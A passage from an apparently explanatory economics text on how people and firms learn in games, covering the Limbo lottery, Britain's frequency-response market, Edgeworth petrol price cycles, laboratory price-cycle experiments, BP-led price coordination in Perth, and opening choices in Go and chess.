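| **average number** | 4,512 | 2,963 | 2,294 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| **median number** | 1,203 | 1,552 | 1,604 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| **overlap with equilibrium** | 45% | 59% | 65% | 73% | 87% |

The overlap is the share of bets that fit the equilibrium distribution. Even if everyone played the equilibrium exactly, random variation would limit the overlap to about 87%. Players were still not at equilibrium in the last week. They picked low numbers too often, and numbers between 1900 and 2000 were popular throughout because people like to pick years.

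### Copying near the winning number

Ordinary reinforcement learning is far too slow to explain this. Only 49 of about 2.6 million bets won the main prize, so hardly anyone would have changed their behaviour because of their own wins.

Belief learning requires information that few players had. Winning numbers appeared on television every evening, but the company published the full list of choices only as raw text files. Even the full list would have been little help in finding the best reply to the previous day's choices. On 43 of the 49 days, people had picked every number below the winner, so no other choice would have won.

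Real players' median choice rose after 280 and 922 won on the first two days. Mohlin and colleagues simulated one version of a player who infers what others are choosing from the winning numbers alone. After those two days, this player concluded that choices were very spread out and would instead have picked 1 from then on.

Mohlin and colleagues propose that people copied numbers close to past winners. In their rule, every number has a weight, which starts as its share of the first day's bets. After each draw, players add a total of 1 to the weights of the winning number and those around it. The winning number gains most, and the gain shrinks steadily to zero at a distance of 1,999. If 2,500 wins, 3,500 gains half as much. Players then pick numbers in proportion to their weights. The weight added after the latest draw makes up half of the total on day 2 but only about 2% on day 49, so learning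 slows down.

Copying winners leads towards equilibrium because crowded numbers seldom win. If too many people pick low numbers, the winners tend to be higher, and copying moves people up. More exactly, the probability that a number wins is the average number of people who pick it times each one's chance of winning. When players copy only the exact winner, the expected motion is therefore close to the replicator dynamic. It is also faster than under reinforcement by a factor equal to the number of players, since everyone learns from each win. (With copying of nearby numbers, simulated players in a small version of the game settled near the equilibrium but not exactly at it.)

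The rule fits the lottery data well, with a sum of squared errors of 0.0044, compared with 0.0107 for the equilibrium and 0.0075 for a noisy form of fictitious play in which players know the full list of choices. However, the rule predicted only one day ahead, because Mohlin and colleagues gave it the real winning number every day.

They also devised the rule after seeing the data, so their laboratory experiments are an important test of it. In a scaled-down lottery with numbers up to 99 and about 27 players, people saw only the winning number and still came close to equilibrium within a few rounds. Over the first 20 rounds, copying fitted better than a version of reinforcement learning in which players also reinforced numbers near their own wins. The rule did well in two new games without refitting, but it did badly in a beauty contest, where 95% of players were choosing the equilibrium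 number by round 10.

The lottery results have other possible explanations. The records contain only daily totals, so some of the change may have come from new players replacing old ones. Lasting differences between players could also make copying seem to explain the data better than belief learning, much as Wilcox showed for reinforcement. Limbo also paid small prizes for numbers near the winner, so more people had their choices reinforced than the 49 main winners. These prizes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the laboratory game had none.

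### Power stations in a new market

National Grid, which runs Britain's transmission network, has to keep the frequency of the electricity supply close to 50 hertz. It pays power stations to stand ready to change their output within seconds, a service called frequency response. Stations had to provide it at a fixed price until November 2005, when they began to submit monthly bids instead. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed the market for six years. Demand and the set of firms hardly changed for the first three and a half, so learning is a plausible explanation for the changes in bids during that time:

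| period | average price, £ per megawatt-hour | generating units that changed their bid each month | typical change, £ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2005 to February 2007** | rose from 3.1 to 7.2 | 4 in 10 | 1 to 3 |
| **March 2007 to May 2009** | fell to 4.8 | 3 in 10 | 1 |
| **June 2009 to October 2011** | stayed between 4.3 and 5.1 | 3 in 10 | 0.5 |

At first, some firms experimented, some followed a leader and some left their bids alone for months. Drax, the largest seller, hired a trader for this market in 2006 and raised its bids sharply. Barking and Seabank, two stations that had priced themselves out of the market, then cut their bids and took customers from Drax, which had to lower its bids too. At the end of 2007 Drax tried a higher bid for two months, but nobody followed and it abandoned the attempt.

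The market took three and a half to four years to settle. Firms had little reason to hurry, because although their bids were typically 15% to 20% away from what would have been best in hindsight, this cost the ten largest firms only 0.5% to 8% of profit.

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated demand and costs, and then compared several learning rules with the Nash equilibrium. They left out the first period because no simple rule could account for so much varied experimentation. The table shows the average error in the predicted price, in pounds per megawatt-hour, when firms also have to learn how sensitive National Grid is to price:

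| firms choose | falling prices | stable prices |
|---|---|---|
| **the best reply to rivals' latest bids** | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| **the best reply to all past bids, weighted equally** | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| **the Nash equilibrium** | 0.42 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, firms seem to have responded mainly to their rivals' recent bids. Memory-loss rates between 0.4 and 1 per month fitted about equally well, which means firms forgot much faster than Camerer and Ho's laboratory subjects. The rule could predict the whole period from its starting point with an average error of only 0.31. Once prices were stable, the equilibrium did almost as well as the best learning rule.

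The equilibrium performs well in the last period partly because Doraszelski and colleagues estimated costs by assuming that firms' bids were, on average, optimal then. The rule that beat the equilibrium in the middle period may not be the one firms used. The price fell by about 9 pence a month, so a forecast that repeated the last price would probably have been closer than any of these models. The comparison also left out rules based on copying or reinforcement, although some firms appeared to follow others.

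Collusion is a less likely explanation. Firms' bids did not tend to change together, and the collusive arrangements that Doraszelski and colleagues tested would have implied negative costs.

### How price cycles work

Prices settled in the electricity market, but in some markets they keep falling slowly and then jumping. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it for firms with limited capacity. It can also arise when some customers do not compare prices.

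Suppose two petrol stations buy fuel at 100 cents a litre and can charge at most 112. Each has 15 loyal customers who buy one litre whatever the price, and another 70 drivers go wherever petrol is cheaper. The stations take turns to change price, in whole cents, and each picks the best reply to the other's current price:

1. If one station charges 112, the other charges 111 and sells to 85 drivers, earning 935 cents. Matching the price of 112 would earn only 600.
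2. The first station replies with 110, the second with 109, and so on down to 103.
3. Against a price of 103, cutting to 102 would earn 170 cents and matching would earn 150. Charging 112 to the loyal customers alone earns 180, so the station jumps to 112.
4. The other station replies with 111, and the price cuts begin again.

This loop of best replies is like those in random games, but it has ten steps. Petrol prices that follow this pattern are weak evidence for such short-sighted behaviour, because Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that two sellers who take turns setting prices and plan ahead can produce the same pattern in equilibrium.

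### Price cycles in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, studied a market in which six sellers could change their prices at any time and computers played the buyers. In one version, two thirds of the buyers saw one price and the rest saw two. In equilibrium, prices are spread between 0.90 and 1.80, and a seller charging the lowest price earns as much as one charging the highest because it sells twice as much. Learning theory predicts that prices in this version will cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a second version, 80% of buyers saw one price, 10% saw two and 10% saw three, and prices should settle into a stable spread.

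Sellers followed a less regular version of the petrol stations' cycle. Prices fell and bunched together as sellers undercut one another, then a few sellers jumped to high prices and the rest gradually followed. Cason and colleagues tracked the median price and the gap between the upper and lower quartiles, and counted cycles with a tripwire, as in their rock-paper-scissors experiment. When sellers could see rivals' prices and what every price would earn, the rotation index averaged between 0.58 and 0.66 in both versions. When prices could change instantly, the cycles were about two thirds larger in the unstable version (0.145 compared with 0.087), but they persisted in the stable one.

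The cycles also persisted in versions of the experiment that were more like a real market. Some sellers were business people, nearly half of whom had set prices at work, and their cycles were only slightly less regular than the students'. Cycles continued even when sellers could see neither their rivals' prices nor what other prices would earn. But these sellers had played four practice periods with full information, so they were not learning from their own profits alone.

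An observer who looked only at average prices could miss the cycles. In the stable version, with full information, the median price was between 1.47 and 1.50, close to the predicted 1.48. In the unstable version, it was between 1.32 and 1.34, above the predicted 1.20.

### Petrol stations that learned to coordinate

Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must report the next day's prices to the government by 2 pm and then keep them for 24 hours. The government publishes all of them. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) used these records to follow prices at every station from 2001 to 2015. At stations with price cycles, price jumps averaged 11 cents a litre and the daily cuts that followed averaged 1.3 cents.

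For the first eight years, prices could jump on any day of the week, and the average cycle length varied between 7 and 35 days. By 2012, nearly all of the large chains' stations raised their prices every Thursday, and most then cut them by exactly 2 cents a day. Six of these cuts offset a 12-cent jump, so the cycle could repeat every week.

BP, the largest chain, brought this about over three years:

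- **April 2009.** After a collapse in oil prices had interrupted the cycle, BP began raising its prices on Wednesdays. Its rivals followed on Thursdays.
- **August 2009.** Caltex moved to Fridays and the others went with it. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months, although this left its prices 10% to 15% above its rivals' for two days a week. It then gave up, and the cycle broke down.
- **Early 2010.** BP skipped its Wednesday increase once and raised prices at 38 stations on a Thursday. The following week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all chose Thursday, while BP returned to leading on Wednesdays.
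- **About ten weeks later.** BP again waited until Thursday. Caltex raised its prices that day too, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday, so they evidently still needed BP's lead.
- **2011 and 2012.** BP repeated the test five times while using fewer and fewer stations to lead. Woolworths and Coles now raised their prices on Thursday without a signal, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading altogether.

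The average margin over the wholesale price in Perth rose from 4.9 cents before March 2010 to 10.0 cents afterwards. Margins were rising across Australia, so learning in Perth explains only part of this. Perth's margin rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents more than margins in other cities, depending on the years included.

None of the simple rules for responding to payoffs describes this kind of learning. A station that only wanted to do well the next day would have cut its price by more than 2 cents, because drivers respond strongly to small differences. BP instead gave up sales for a day or two at a time to change what its rivals would do later. The chains could see at once who had followed, using the same records that let drivers compare prices. In the laboratory markets where firms learned to follow one another's output cuts, they also had complete information about their rivals and met the same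 ones hundreds of times.

Byrne and de Roos interpret the weeks without a Wednesday increase as deliberate tests. Changes in costs did not predict these weeks, and BP always returned immediately to its previous pattern, which makes random variation unlikely. Prices alone cannot rule out private contact between the chains, though so many failed attempts would be odd if the chains had already agreed on a plan.

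A more recent study of petrol prices, *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026), suggests that such learning is rarely smooth. It describes three years of price wars and experiments in which firms revealed their own strategies and learned their rivals'. The price leaders then gradually adopted a new way of signalling with prices, and all the firms' profits grew steadily.

### Opening moves in Go and chess

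Board games offer much longer records that identify the player behind every choice. In 2014 Bret Beheim, Calvin Thigpen and Richard McElreath published a study of opening moves in six decades of professional Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory.

For any date, the archive shows how often a player had used an opening and how successfully, and how everyone else had fared with it. Researchers can therefore take players with similar results of their own and compare their choices when the opening was doing well for others with their choices when it was doing badly. Players who respond to others' results are probably learning from them, while those who respond to their own results when others' are the same are learning individually. Beheim and colleagues found both kinds of learning. Players differed greatly in how much they responded to the rest of the population,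 and this also varied with age and nationality.

Go players have good reason to look at others' games. After 50 games with an opening, a player's win rate still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point advantage would take thousands of games, and professionals together play that many much sooner than any one player does.

Players can still appear to copy each other when they are responding to the same change. In Go, White receives points to compensate for moving second, and Japanese tournaments raised this compensation from 4.5 points to 5.5 and later to 6.5. Such a change may alter an opening's value for everybody at once, so players could switch together even if nobody watched anyone else. A new reply that defeats an opening has the same effect. Win rates are also misleading if stronger players adopt an opening first, because their skill then explains part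 of its success.

In 2023 Egor Lappo, Noah Rosenberg and Marcus Feldman analysed how often leading chess players chose particular moves over several decades. In some positions, players favoured moves that had become rare, perhaps because opponents were less prepared for them. In others, the pattern was consistent with copying successful or famous players. But the researchers' model describes the population's choices, not each person's learning. Many players now also study the same computer analysis, so two who adopt a move in the same month may have consulted the same program rather than copied each other.
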